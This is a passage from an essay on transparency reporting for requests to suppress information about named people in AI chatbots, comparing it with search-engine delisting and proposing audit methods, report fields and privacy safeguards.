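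Google publishes a detailed delisting report for Search, but we found no equivalent for its Gemini chatbot. Google's *California Privacy Rights Report* lists 16 deletion requests and no correction requests in 2025 from Californians who contacted the company. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, reports 65 deletion requests and no correction requests. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's, which cover users everywhere and may include changes people made with automatic tools.

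Anthropic publishes a good deal about enforcement against its own users. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. When Anthropic launched these reports, it also included the number of appeals against bans and how many succeeded. Google's delisting report lacks this kind of figure. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* mentions that the company and its outside search provider block web addresses with illegal content. They could use the same mechanism to keep a delisted page out of an answer, but I found no figures on requests from named people.

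All About Cookies' *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training* describes a Meta form where people can raise concerns about personal information in an AI response. The form asks for the prompts and screenshots. I found no count of these complaints. Meta's *Transparency report* for 2023 combines California privacy requests for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and other products.

Microsoft publishes a report on Bing's search results every six months, but it doesn't mention the company's Copilot chatbot. Microsoft's reports on government demands, copyright and harmful content don't appear to cover Copilot's statements about named people either.

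Delisting reports also contained little detail at first. But by the fourth year of delisting, Google was publishing the share of requests it granted for each type of content, and ChatGPT has now been available for four years.

### Testing a missing link and a silent chatbot

Without such reports, outsiders can still run their own tests, which is fairly simple for a search engine. Someone in Europe who wants to know whether Google has delisted page A for Ana Ruiz can search for the page's title, then for the title together with her name. If the page appears only in the first search, Google has almost certainly delisted it.

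Searching for her name alone is less reliable, because the page may just rank too low to notice. For 26 of the 80 requesters, Xue and colleagues could not find the article among the first 200 results for the name even on google.com, which still showed delisted links at the time. If page A is missing from both searches, the newspaper may have blocked it from search engines. On one popular Italian news site, Bertram and colleagues found that about 20% of the URLs people had asked Google to delist were on the site's own list of pages for search engines to ignore, including some that Google had refused to delist.

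Now suppose a chatbot answers that it has no information about Ana Ruiz. It may never have learned anything about her, or the provider may have suppressed the information in one of several ways. A tester could reword the question, then paste in page A and ask what happened to her house. The results would probably look like this:

| Reason for the silence | Reworded question | Question about the pasted page |
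|---|---|---|
| Filter on her name | Still blocked if the name appears | Blocked |
| Trained refusal | May get an answer | May still decline |
| Unlearning | May get an answer | Answers from the page |
| Page A kept out of retrieval | May get an answer from another source | Answers from the page |
| Ignorance | No answer, or an invented one | Answers from the page |

The second test can expose a name filter, which is roughly how users worked out what was happening with "David Mayer". It can't distinguish between the last three rows. To do that, the tester needs to ask about comparable people, such as others who lost houses in auctions announced in the same newspaper. If the chatbot can describe their auctions but not hers, suppression becomes more likely, though she may have appeared in fewer documents.

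A chatbot's answers also vary, so each comparison takes many questions, whereas two searches are usually enough to check a link. The provider can check much more easily by asking the same questions with its filter on and off. Outsiders can't do that with a closed chatbot, so they depend more on the provider's reporting than they do with a search engine.

This difficulty also protects requesters. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone types a listed name reveals who made a request, and a script could find these people by trying every name in a newspaper archive. If the chatbot instead quietly leaves out one fact, an attacker has to know what to look for and run many comparisons.

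### A reporting table for language models

A useful report for chatbots could take some fields from Google's published figures, add two that have always been missing, and add three that only make sense for language models:

| Field | Status | What the provider would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Carries over | Separate counts of people, requests and facts |
| Requester type | Carries over | Private individuals, minors, public figures, officials |
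| Grant rate | Carries over | Rates by requester and by type of information |
| Time | Carries over | Median time to a decision, and until the measure works |
| Agreement between reviewers | Missing for search too | Results for a sample that two people decide separately |
| Overturned decisions | Missing for search too | Reversals by an authority or a court |
| Measure used | New | Shares for retrieval, filters, refusals and changes to the weights |
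| Over-blocking rate | New | Wrongly stopped answers |
| Recurrence | New | Facts that reappear after a model update |

Some of these need careful definitions. Two reviewers will often agree by chance. If each grants 44.5% of requests at random, they agree 0.445² + 0.555² = 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

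If the reviewers agree on 90% of the sample, κ is (0.90 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance.

The over-blocking rate depends on the denominator. In the earlier example with 40 women called Ana Ruiz, the filter on a name and a topic wrongly stopped 45 answers. Those were 69% of the 65 answers it stopped, but only 4.6% of the 970 harmless answers. A provider could make this filter look good by publishing only the second figure, so providers should publish both.

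The reported recurrence rate depends on how many answers the provider tests, since 20 can easily miss a rare statement that 300 would reveal. A provider that tests fewer answers will report a better result, unless it must also publish how many it tested.

Providers should also report requests about false statements separately from requests about true statements that the requester considers outdated. A high grant rate is good when the requests concern invented crimes, but could be worrying when they concern true reports of professional misconduct.

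### Whether the cost is too high

Reviewers need to know who made a request and what it concerns before they can decide it, so recording these details adds little work. Google already records them for every URL.

The quality checks cost more, but they can use samples. A random sample of 400 decisions gives a rate accurate to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. A second reviewer handling eight requests a day would need 50 working days to check the sample. Testing 400 suppressed facts with 300 answers each requires 120,000 answers per model, which a program can generate and check. These expenses are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

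The objection is stronger for a small provider. If it receives ten requests a year, readers can learn almost nothing from its grant rate, and it may not have a second reviewer. It could report only the number of requests and the measures it used, or combine several years' figures.

### Whether the figures could identify people

Totals can identify someone when they cover very small groups. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received one request from Liechtenstein, for one URL, and granted it. This reveals little on its own, but if Microsoft had added that the requester was a serving member of parliament, the requester could have been one of only 25 people.

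A provider can avoid this by combining the figures for small countries or leaving out any number below ten. But if it leaves out only one country's number and publishes the total and every other country's number, anyone can calculate the missing one by subtraction.

Anonymised cases are more likely than statistics to reveal who someone is. A person who follows politics in the relevant country might well recognise the politician in Google's example from the 2012 articles and the book. A provider could change or omit details that didn't affect the decision, or wait a few years before publishing a case.

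Publishing the measures might also help people get around them. For instance, someone who knows that a provider filters names might try a misspelling. But the percentage of all requests handled with each measure doesn't reveal which measure protects which person, and determined users will try misspellings anyway.

Some questions, such as whether the provider weighed an old conviction sensibly, can't be answered without the actual requests. Independent researchers could examine a confidential sample, but after the Lumen decision a provider would need a clear legal basis for sharing it. Removing the names might not make the requests anonymous, since a detailed description of an auction or a trial can identify the person. Data protection authorities can already demand a company's records. They could examine a random sample that includes granted requests, which nobody normally appeals, and publish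 only the share of requests they would have decided differently.
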